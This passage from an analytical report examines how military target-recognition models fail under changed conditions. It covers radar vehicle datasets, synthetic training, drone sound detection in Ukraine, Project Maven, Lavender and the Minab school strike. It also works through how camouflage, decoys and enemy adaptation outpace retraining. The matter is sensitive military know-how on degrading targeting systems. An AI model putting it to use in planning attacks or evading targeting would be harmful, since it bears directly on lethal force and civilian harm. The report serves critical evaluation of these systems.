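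Leaving an angle out of the training images for only some vehicles made recognition of those vehicles at that angle worse than leaving it out for all vehicles. In one test, networks trained on all 40 types at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, they recognised the other ten types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for networks trained without any 60-degree images. The networks trained on 30 types at 60 degrees assigned 89.5 percent of the 60-degree images of the other ten to one of those 30, compared with about 75 percent expected from random guessing. They seem to have learned that a view from 60 degrees meant one of those 30 types.

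Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6 percent, so a user could easily conclude that the system worked reasonably well at that angle. A military archive might have a similar gap if it contained enemy tanks from every angle but tractors from only one. If the effect carried over, the system might label a tractor seen from a new angle as a tank, but this is an extrapolation because Shaya tested only civilian vehicles. The effect was also small when the gap was 15 degrees, with accuracy on the missing types falling only from 71.0 to 68.6 percent.

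### Training on simulated radar images

Developers can also fill gaps with synthetic radar images, using software that calculates how radar pulses would bounce off a 3D model. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) produced 21,600 images of the MSTAR vehicles in under ten minutes on one graphics card. They used 3D models from the internet and did not adjust them to match the real vehicles. Networks trained only on these images got 86 percent of the real MSTAR test images right, up from about 71 percent in an earlier study that also trained only on simulated images.

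That is still about 13 points below the score of networks trained on real images. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the vehicles appear. Networks trained on real images can also use the real grass, which a simulator cannot reproduce patch by patch, but this probably explains less of the gap, because Shaya's network got 98.5 percent from the centre of the image alone.

Some of those differences depend on the ground, because radar pulses bounce between it and the vehicle. Differences in the simulated ground surface alone could lower accuracy by more than 4 points. The researchers then simulated each view on 30 different surfaces, producing 648,000 images, and accuracy rose to 87 percent. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues had reached almost 88 percent by mixing images from two simulators, hoping the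 simulators' errors would partly cancel out.

Higher scores often come from an easier test. SAMPLE, a public dataset of paired real and simulated images, covers less than a fifth of compass directions, and its makers took care to match the 3D models to the actual vehicles. Some methods score almost 95 percent on it, but in an earlier experiment by members of the same French team, the score fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable setup.

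The choice of network and training method also makes a large difference. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks on SAMPLE's simulated images, and the networks identified between 36 and 79 percent of the real images correctly. When the team randomly varied the noise and the brightness of the background in the training images, the same networks scored between 88 and 95 percent, presumably because they relied less on the simulated background.

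Removing the background altogether can lower accuracy. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports two networks that trained on simulated images and scored 91 and 94 percent on real ones, or 89 and 88 percent when the real vehicles had unfamiliar backgrounds. When software first removed everything except the vehicle and its shadow, both networks fell to about 70 percent on the real images. The software can remove parts of a vehicle that doesn't stand out clearly from the ground. Shaya's 8-point gain relied on boxes drawn by annotators, which a system in the field would not have.

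### Hearing drones in battlefield noise

Few published experiments use data from real combat. One that does is *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026), which tests whether software can recognise small drones by their sound. All three authors are affiliated with Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network. They used recordings from two kinds of microphone, one mounted 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers and the other placed about a metre above the ground near the front, where it also picks up voices, music and machinery.

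The tower recordings were plentiful but contained no examples of small drones. Of the about 68,000 nine-second clips in the main training set, only 441 included small drones, a little over an hour of sound, and these came from field tests away from the fighting. The validation recordings were made in the winter, some in field tests and some in combat zones. The test recordings were made the following spring, all in combat zones and at new locations.

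The table uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low.

| System | Winter F1 | Spring F1 | Spring precision | Spring recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 91.4% | 49.8% | 88.8% | 34.6% |
| Zvook's earlier system | 96.4% | 69.1% | 81.6% | 59.9% |
| Best improved network | 97.1% | 78.6% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| Two improved networks combined | 98.2% | 82.2% | 92.7% | 73.9% |

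The basic network performed well in winter but missed about two thirds of the clips with drones in spring. Most of its alarms were still correct, so troops who checked only the alarms might not have noticed the misses. The improved systems did much better, though even the best missed about a quarter. The last three systems also trained on a larger dataset, with about ten times as many clips of small drones. But two improved networks trained only on the smaller dataset reached 81.1 percent when combined, so the extra data explains little of the gain.

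The most useful change was mixing background noise from both kinds of microphone into the training clips. This raised the spring score from 59.7 to 75.6 percent but lowered the winter score from 96.2 to 83.2 percent. A developer who went by the winter score at that point would have rejected the change.

The season, the locations and the amount of fighting all changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects. In its measurements, the background noise changed much more between winter and spring than the sound of the drones did. About half of the ground-microphone clips in the spring test contained a drone, so precision would be lower on a front with fewer drones.

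### What these tests leave out

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 260 works and still describes recognition in real operational environments as challenging. The standard tests leave out much of the difficulty. In MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, someone has already found the vehicle and cut out a small image around it. An ATRNet-STAR image covers a patch of ground less than 20 metres across, and a square kilometre contains more than 2,500 such patches, nearly all of them empty. A system that wrongly reported a vehicle in one out of every thousand empty patches would produce two or three false alarms per square kilometre, and the accuracy figures would not show them.

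Every vehicle in the standard tests is of a type included in the training set, so the tests don't show what a network would do with a vehicle it has no category for.

They also provide very little evidence of how often a system would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Almost all the vehicles in MSTAR are military, while those in ATRNet-STAR are all civilian. Liu and colleagues combined the two datasets into a test with 50 vehicle types. The best network scored 85.2 percent, but this figure treats mistaking one car for another the same as mistaking a car for a tank. The datasets also come from different radars and different places, so a network could tell military from civilian vehicles by those differences alone.

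ATRNet-STAR's five scenes cover only a small part of civilian life. The researchers kept their vehicles apart and left out crowded places such as car parks. They collected most of the images at night, without rain. The scenes also include no damaged buildings, burned-out cars or roads full of refugees.

*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) reports results for "thermal" and "night vision" images, but these are ordinary photographs recoloured by software. A thermal camera records heat, which the original photographs did not capture. The researchers also trained a separate model for each kind of image, so the results do not show how well a model performs when conditions change.

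The radar tests also involve no opponent. For ATRNet-STAR, researchers parked the vehicles and knew where each one was, and nobody tried to hide them or changed them after seeing which ones the networks recognised. Even the camouflage experiment described earlier used a fixed set of photographs. An army losing vehicles to a particular weapon can keep changing the vehicles' appearance until the weapon starts to miss them.

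## What happened when military systems met new conditions

Military recognition systems have faced large changes in conditions in real use, but armies seldom publish test results for them. Most of the evidence comes from officials' remarks, interviews with developers and journalists' reporting, which rarely define the scores they give. This evidence can show that a system did worse in a new place, and sometimes roughly how much worse, but seldom which change was the cause.

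### Cameras on roads that the fighting left behind

In early 2022, Russian equipment was moving along main roads across much of Ukraine. To track it, the volunteers who later became the Avengers team collected footage from fixed cameras beside these roads, annotated it, and trained models to recognise the vehicles. CSIS reports that the footage and the models became less useful after Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and could no longer drive freely in most areas.

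CSIS gives no accuracy figures, and the models may not have become less accurate. A fixed camera keeps the same view of the same road, so a model could have recognised Russian tanks as well as before if any had come. The clearest change was a drop in the share of passing vehicles that were Russian, which is label shift. With almost no real targets left on those roads, nearly every alarm would have been false, even if the false-positive rate had stayed the same.

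Using the roadside models at the new front would have added covariate shift, because the new footage came from drones and varied in viewing angle, resolution and vehicle size. CSIS does not say whether the team ever ran those models on drone video. The team put its effort into labelled drone footage and a platform for training new models, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a model can lose its purpose than of how badly it recognises objects in a new setting.

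### A missile seen from above

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described a clearer failure of recognition in an experimental US Air Force program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time with this data.

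The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is a bigger change than the article's word "subtle" suggests. The published account doesn't separate their effects. The change in angle alone might have been enough to cause the failure, since a steeper view sharply lowered accuracy in the ATRNet-STAR radar tests.

Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which was about 90 percent. A developer who had set a confidence threshold slightly below that, expecting most of the accepted calls to be correct, could have accepted mostly wrong ones. A higher threshold might not have helped much, because nothing in Simpson's account suggests that the program's confidence was higher when it was right.

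He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, similarly said in the article that a system becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images of one kind and too few from other distances and viewpoints. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get.

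Simpson did not give the program's score in the original conditions, the number of test images or his definition of "accurate". In March 2026, Air Force Times described the 25 percent figure as a result in "real conditions", but it came from a test of an experimental program. Five years later, newer networks might do better on the same images.

### Maven outside the desert

More figures exist for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's target-recognition models from Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that combines their detections with many other kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. Only the recognition models have accuracy scores of the kind discussed here.

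Defense One (2017) reported on the trials in the Middle East that produced the earliest scores. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Bloomberg's Katrina Manson gathered more data for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. The Economist reviewed the book in *Point, click, destroy* (2026), and Manson discussed it with The Wire China.

| Setting | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
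| Middle East, first days of trials, 2017 | About 60% |
| Middle East, just over a week into the trials | About 80% |
| Afghanistan | About 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% |
| All conditions, published in 2024 | About 60% |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Under 30% |

The pattern is consistent, but the numbers may not all measure the same thing. Manson called the Ukrainian figures "detection scores". If they were average precision, a score of 30 would not mean that seven in ten calls were wrong. The 70 percent "success rate" in Afghanistan could be precision, recall or something else.

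In the Philippines, the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and the objects were different too. Either change could have lowered the score. But some of Maven's early errors had little to do with moving between theatres. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's models for Somalia had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Yet early algorithms there labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In Afghanistan the next year, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

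Poor annotation may explain part of this. The Maven team first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labeled images inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on them out of frustration. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results.

In the 2017 trials, the software looked for people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone. Its developers updated it several times during the trials, and its performance quickly rose from about 60 to 80 percent. The gain shows that rapid updates can help in one place with one kind of camera, but not how the updated software would have done anywhere else.

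### Retraining for Ukraine

When Maven's models were first used in Ukraine, they had been trained on little imagery of snow or Russian armour. According to Manson, they couldn't recognise tanks or distinguish intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. This made them useless for assessing battle damage, which requires determining whether a tank still works. Even a model that detects tanks correctly can fail at this if its training data doesn't include destroyed tanks labelled as a separate category.

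The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms. The scores started to recover after retraining, though Manson gives no figure for how far. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes algorithms retrained overnight, while Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts can be true if each update took a night and it took many updates to produce a useful model.

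Tanks lined up on a road are among the easiest military targets to recognise from above. If the new test images also came from that column, the recovered scores would be weak evidence of how well the models could recognise tanks dispersed among trees later in the war. The team had also cut its algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If it chose them using the same images, that could have inflated the scores further.

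Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of an area 10 kilometres by 10 would produce 1,000 of them. The most "points of interest" that US staff passed to Ukraine in one day in 2022 was 267, Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. The comparison is rough, because the two numbers may come from different periods and nobody has reported how much ground Maven searched that day. But it suggests that detections needed a lot of sorting before they became reports someone could use.

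Moving Maven's models from satellites to drones caused further problems. From 2023, the team collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships for models meant to run on US drones. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". This was partly for organisational reasons, as the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drone. Conditions at sea also contributed, because a drop of spray on the lens can be enough to interrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera.

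### Comparing Maven with analysts

In data published in 2024, human analysts were right 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. It is unclear how the Pentagon measured this difference. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to compare algorithms with people because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

Maven's developers also objected to the comparison itself. They argued that software can search far more territory than people can, and faster, and that people can then check what it finds. *Point, click, destroy* recounts an incident in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. One video cannot establish how often this would happen, but it shows why an average score can miss something that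 matters a lot in practice.

The software would not be safe even if it matched the analysts' 84 percent, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The paper rejects average human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. An analyst who misses a tank in fog probably knows that the view is poor, but the Air Force program's confidence did not reflect that it was wrong three times in four.

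Official figures since 2024 mostly concern speed and scale. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* quotes an 80 percent improvement in a single year in latency, the delay before the models return their detections. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports over 20,000 active users. It also describes an accreditation scheme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven's computer vision. Under the scheme, the agency judges the accuracy and reliability of models. It had accredited two, one of them from Maven. Outsiders can learn little from an accreditation unless they know the standard the model met and the conditions of the test.

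CSIS says Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people using the platform performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. This comparison measures how efficiently staff process targets, and CSIS gives no newer figure for how often the recognition models are right. The models have very probably improved too, but the public record does not show by how much, or whether they still lose half their accuracy in snow.

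### Camouflage in Ukraine

In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets "are all still camouflaged". He thought it worked well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open, and said that his company leaves the strike decision to an operator.

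Air Force Times wrote that the Pentagon's figures for Maven support Matviyuk. They fit his general point but measure something else. His estimate was of the share of targets that a drone captures, which sounds like recall, whereas the Pentagon's figures show a fall in Maven's accuracy caused by bad weather and poor visibility. "Capture" may also mean locking on to a target that a person has already found, in which case his estimate would concern the tracker and be little evidence of the drone's ability to find targets itself.

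He gave no count of targets and described no test, so "less than half" is best read as a drone maker's experience with his own products. The figure is still useful because companies have little reason to understate what their drones can do. By contrast, CSIS's 2025 study of Ukraine found that AI software counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye. Both claims can be true if the software spots netted vehicles better than a tired operator does but still misses most of them.

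The same study reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A buyer who saw only a demonstration on a clear day could therefore expect about twice the range that crews usually get in combat.

### Finding a vehicle without knowing who is in it

On the night of the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and badly wounded a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

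The software found the vehicle after people had failed to, and a test of how well Maven found vehicles would have counted the detection as correct. But an image of a moving vehicle at night could hardly have shown whether the men inside were fighters.

*Maven's dawn* also examined US operations in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. It found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not establish that Maven caused the rise, because other things may have changed at the same time. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is also still classified, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others.

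### Lavender and the definition of a militant

Israel's Lavender system made disputed classifications of people, using records about them instead of pictures. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used it in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the system learned from information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched the rest of the population for similar patterns, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and gave each person a rating.

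The model's output depends heavily on who counts as a known militant in the training data. One source said that the data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. A civil defence worker may phone many of the same people as a fighter. If the training records label him a militant, a model working as designed will flag others like him.

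The officers said that a check of several hundred people had found the system about 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. A check that uses the same loose definition as the training data cannot show how many of the people marked are fighters. Suppose that 90 of 100 people marked by a system are affiliated with the group, but 18 of those 90 are police or civil defence workers. The system is then 90 percent accurate by the loose definition, but only 72 percent of the people it marked are fighters. Better data on phone use would not fix this, because the training labels do not separate fighters from other affiliated people.

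The Israeli army disputed the account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. The officers described checks of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army has not published the training records or the results of the accuracy check, so outsiders can't determine whether Lavender was a classifier in the sense Abraham described or how its makers defined the label.

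### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Maven Smart System had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and over 120 members of Congress soon asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Later evidence points to a target record that people had failed to update.

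The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the record. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years late.

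The school was already classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. No account so far describes a recognition model misidentifying it as a naval building from a current image. A more accurate classifier would have helped only if someone had run it on recent images and compared the result with the record. Something similar happened without AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The embassy had moved, but a map had not been updated. Someone had doubts and tried to call, but could not reach the right person in time.

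AI still played a part in Minab, though a different one. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected it to. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies.

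Staff also had less time and help to notice the mistake. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error, but the playground was visible in commercial images.

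In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete by then. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials planned in October to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. There has been no sign of its release since. The report may explain how Maven came to recommend the site and whether anyone did the optional check on the intelligence behind it.

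## Opponents who change in response to the system

An army that keeps losing trucks to a particular drone has a reason to change what the drone's camera records, and it will keep whichever changes save trucks. Most of the other changes that disrupted these systems had nothing to do with the systems. For example, jungle covered the Philippines long before Maven's developers collected any training images.

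A shift caused by opponents adapting is worse for a model than a random one. Suppose an army could alter its trucks in ten ways. Nine of them would lower a model's accuracy from 85 to 80 percent, and the tenth would lower it to 50. If crews picked at random, accuracy would average 77 percent. But crews copy the trucks that come back, which they can do without understanding the model or even knowing that the drone has one. Sooner or later most of them will use the tenth alteration, and accuracy will approach 50 percent.

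In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. If an app predicts that a street will be empty and sends every driver there, for example, the street becomes busy. In war, the people affected also want the prediction to fail. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, explains that the detector is at a disadvantage because its developers have to move first and it then stays fixed while its opponents respond. Anyone who can change their text enough to cross the detector's decision boundary will always get past it.

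An army cannot always do the equivalent of rewording a text, which takes almost no effort. A tank still has to move, fire and carry a crew, and every net or cage takes time to fit or adds weight. A tank that stays under a roof to avoid drones is safe, but it isn't fighting. A weapon can therefore be useful to its owner even as its accuracy falls.

How well an army can respond also depends on what it knows about the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes opponents who have access to a model's internal values from those who can only observe its outputs. On a battlefield the outputs are strikes, which the other side can easily observe. An army can sometimes learn more from wreckage, as when investigators found a list of target types in a module from the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software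 because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. Encryption protects the model's internal values, but the enemy can still see what the drones hit.

### What armies change

Camouflage and added structures mostly lower recall. The vehicle is still a military vehicle but no longer resembles the training images, which is covariate shift. The change in appearance is sometimes a side effect. Crews weld cages onto tanks mainly to keep explosives away from the armour, but the cages also give the tanks an unfamiliar outline.

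Decoys lower precision instead. According to CSIS, both Russia and Ukraine often use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse both software and human operators. Decoys that are good enough cause concept shift, because an image that used to show a tank now sometimes shows a balloon. Suppose a front has 100 tanks and 100 convincing decoys, and a model flags 90 of each. Its recall is still 90 percent, but its precision is only 50 percent, and training it on more pictures of tanks would not help.

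Camouflage also calls for a lower confidence threshold, while decoys call for a higher one. If an army uses both, lowering the threshold can lead the weapon to attack more decoys, and raising it can make the weapon miss more camouflaged targets.

New vehicles can defeat a system in ways that have little to do with recognition. Russia's newest Geran attack drones have jet engines, which leave Ukrainian crews much less time to intercept them. Intelligence Online's *Ukraine air defences struggle against Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a shortage of radars and the lack of mass-produced high-speed interceptors. Even if a model recognised every jet-powered Geran, crews would still need interceptors fast enough to reach them.

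Armies also change how they move. About two weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, the British general Nick Perry said that Iranian forces were flying their drones "much lower and therefore they are more effective", according to The National's *Ukraine-tested Shahed interceptors offered to Gulf states as Iran threat grows* (2026). Defence Secretary John Healey said that Russia had taught them to do this. If so, a countermeasure from one war was reused in another, as training data can be.

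### Retraining against the clock

Buzzard (2026), who led the US and NATO commands that support Ukraine, describes adaptation in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* as a cycle in which an army observes, learns, adapts, fights and starts again. Buzzard argues that the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. The argument is about whole armies, including their tactics and training, but applies closely to recognition models.

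When the enemy adopts a countermeasure, the model's accuracy falls, but nobody observes this directly. Crews notice fewer successful strikes, which could also be due to jamming, bad weather or an enemy that has moved away. If accuracy starts at 85 percent and drops to 50 percent on only the tenth of enemy vehicles that have changed at first, overall accuracy falls to 81.5 percent, a difference that is easy to mistake for chance.

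Once someone has identified the cause, the developers need footage of the altered vehicles, which the model is now bad at finding. People then have to annotate the footage, and the developers have to retrain the model, test it and load it onto the drones. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently for this reason, according to CSIS. Each update can also break something that used to work. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore calls for repeated testing and careful control over which version is in use, and both take time.

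The delay matters more than it might seem. Suppose that a new countermeasure appears every T weeks and cuts accuracy from 85 to 50 percent, and that a retrained model restores it to 85 percent after r weeks. The average accuracy over the whole cycle is then

average = 85 − 35 × r/T

as long as r is no greater than T. The delay r covers every step from the first appearance of the countermeasure to the arrival of the new model at the front.

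| Delay before the retrained model is in use | New countermeasure every 8 weeks | New countermeasure every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 76% |
| 3 weeks | 72% | 59% |
| 6 weeks | 59% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the retraining time to the time between countermeasures matters. A team that retrains in three weeks against an enemy that adapts every four weeks does as badly as a team that retrains in six weeks against an enemy that adapts every eight. In the bottom right corner, each retrained model arrives two weeks after the next countermeasure, so it is always out of date.

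The numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of how often countermeasures defeat a particular model. But an eight-week interval is plausible. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the innovation cycle at the front at months, or sometimes weeks. Ryan, who has visited Ukraine repeatedly, writes in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that it is a different war every six months. A one-week delay would be short, because Zvook needs about a week just to collect recordings of a new drone.

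Broader training can also raise the average, even without faster retraining. If each drop stopped at 65 percent instead of 50, a team with a three-week delay would average about 77 percent in the eight-week case, up from 72. In the camouflage study, training on edited photographs recovered a similar share of the loss.

The average also gives every week equal weight, but an enemy has good reason to fight more just after introducing a new countermeasure. It could hold the countermeasure back until it is ready to attack. If half of all engagements took place in the first week after each change, even the one-week team would be right in only 67.5 percent of all engagements, although its weekly average would still be 81 percent.

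### Whether the contest settles down

In some cases, repeated retraining leads both sides to settle into stable behaviour. Suppose developers tune a drone detector each month to the altitude at which the enemy flew the month before, and the enemy responds by flying at 1,500 metres minus half the altitude the detector is tuned to. If the detector starts at 1,400 metres, the enemy flies at 800, then at 1,100, 950 and 1,025. The altitudes approach 1,000 metres, where neither side would change anything.

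Suppose the enemy responds twice as strongly, flying at 1,500 metres minus the full altitude the detector is tuned to. It flies at 100 metres, then 1,400, then 100 again, and every retrained detector is tuned to the wrong altitude. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for models that meet certain mathematical conditions, retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, but may never settle if they respond strongly.

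In the second case, the developers make things worse by training only on the latest month. A detector with enough capacity could find the drones at either altitude if it were trained on footage from both. Old footage therefore keeps some value after the enemy abandons the tactic it shows, because the enemy can return to that tactic.

The theory also assumes a simpler opponent than a real army. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) points out that earlier work mostly considers one learning system and a population that reacts to it, although several competing systems may be learning at once. In Ukraine, each army trains recognition models and hides from the other's. Neither has a reason to follow a fixed rule like the one in the altitude example, especially if the other side has worked out the rule.

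### Blind spots that survive retraining

*War as Training Data* (2026), an article from the small research group Epinova, describes a loop in which data from operations train models, and the models shape the next operations. This loop can give a military advantage, as the article says, but it also means that a model affects what evidence its developers will have about its mistakes.

Suppose 100 uncovered trucks and 100 netted trucks pass through a sector each month. A model finds 80 of the uncovered trucks and 20 of the netted ones, so its recall is 50 percent. Drones follow and film only the trucks the model finds, so the archive gains images of 80 uncovered trucks and 20 netted ones. Netted trucks make up half the traffic but only a fifth of the new images.

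If developers also draw their test set from this archive, it will contain only trucks that the model has already found, so measured recall will be close to 100 percent. The enemy has noticed that netted trucks tend to come back, and next month sends 50 uncovered trucks and 150 netted ones. If retraining has not improved the model much, it finds 40 of the uncovered trucks and 30 of the netted ones, and recall in the field falls to 35 percent while the test score barely changes.

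The developers learn from images of the trucks that the model found, while the enemy learns from the trucks that the model missed. This is a selective-labels problem that changes over time, because the model's choices affect what the enemy sends next as well as which images the developers get.

The worst blind spots are the targets a model never detects, because the system collects no data that could correct the error. If a model never detects vehicles parked in barns, no drone follows them and no images of them enter the archive, so the model keeps missing them however often it is retrained. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* warns that retraining can reinforce bias when developers ignore how the data depend on their own system's decisions. If retraining no longer changes a model, the model may be good, or the data may lack evidence of its errors.

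Sightings that do not depend on the model can break the loop. Infantry report vehicles they meet, and reconnaissance crews choose their own routes. Ukrainian archives probably contain many vehicles found in these ways, because people still find and choose most targets. But VEZHA already gives low priority to live video in which its software detects little activity, so people are less likely to look where the software has found nothing. If drones also start to choose their own search areas and targets, the share of independent sightings will shrink further unless armies fly missions mainly to check for vehicles the model misses.

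### How far fresh combat data goes

Many people involved in the war expect a fast flow of combat data to solve most of this problem. In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Hunder (2026) quotes the official as saying that the system with more data, and a better understanding of it, will gain the advantage. The investor Deborah Fairlamb told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage is that it constantly updates its data. According to the same article, Western countries also train on satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets. CEPA concludes that anyone who wants credible autonomous weapons must train them in real war conditions.

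The arithmetic supports part of this view. In the eight-week example, cutting the delay from six weeks to one adds about 22 percentage points of accuracy, probably more than most improvements to a model's design would. A mock-up tank on a test range also won't have the cage that Russian crews invented last month.

Yet experience in Ukraine suggests that even the side with the most data can fall behind. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, a November 2026 article by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that can in principle engage drones by itself, though crews rarely if ever use this function. Technicians and users called it immature and largely ineffective, and blamed a lack of good training data. Sylvia expects remote operators to keep control for some time, because training models against Russia's rapidly changing long-range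 drones is expensive and complex.

This is striking because attack drones are the subject of the Brave1 Dataroom. Sylvia gives no test scores, and interceptor drones may do better than turrets. But according to the article, data can also be plentiful and still insufficient, because Ukraine's armed forces innovate in a decentralised way. This helps them adapt quickly but makes reliable, consistent streams of data hard to obtain.

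Euromaidan Press reported that Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian defence-technology accelerator Brave1, said the percentage of drones hitting their targets is constantly decreasing. This is weaker evidence, because jamming alone could explain the decline and most of the drones probably had no recognition model. It does show that a large archive has not kept Ukraine ahead of every countermeasure.

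The other side of the debate accepts that fresh data helps, but only the army already fighting in that place. An army that starts a war elsewhere can't get recent footage of the enemy's vehicles in the local terrain until the fighting begins. Ukraine's archive is large partly because the war has lasted so long. The newsletter writer ghostfleet warns in *The Combat Data Market* that models trained on one war can inherit its blind spots.

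A calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a model trained on Ukraine is 50 percent accurate for its first three weeks in a new theatre, then 85 percent accurate after it is retrained on data collected there. If the enemy introduces no countermeasures, the model averages 83 percent over a year but only 59 percent over the first four weeks. Many attacks can take place before retraining is possible, as they did on the first day of the US war with Iran.

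### Ukrainian data in the Gulf

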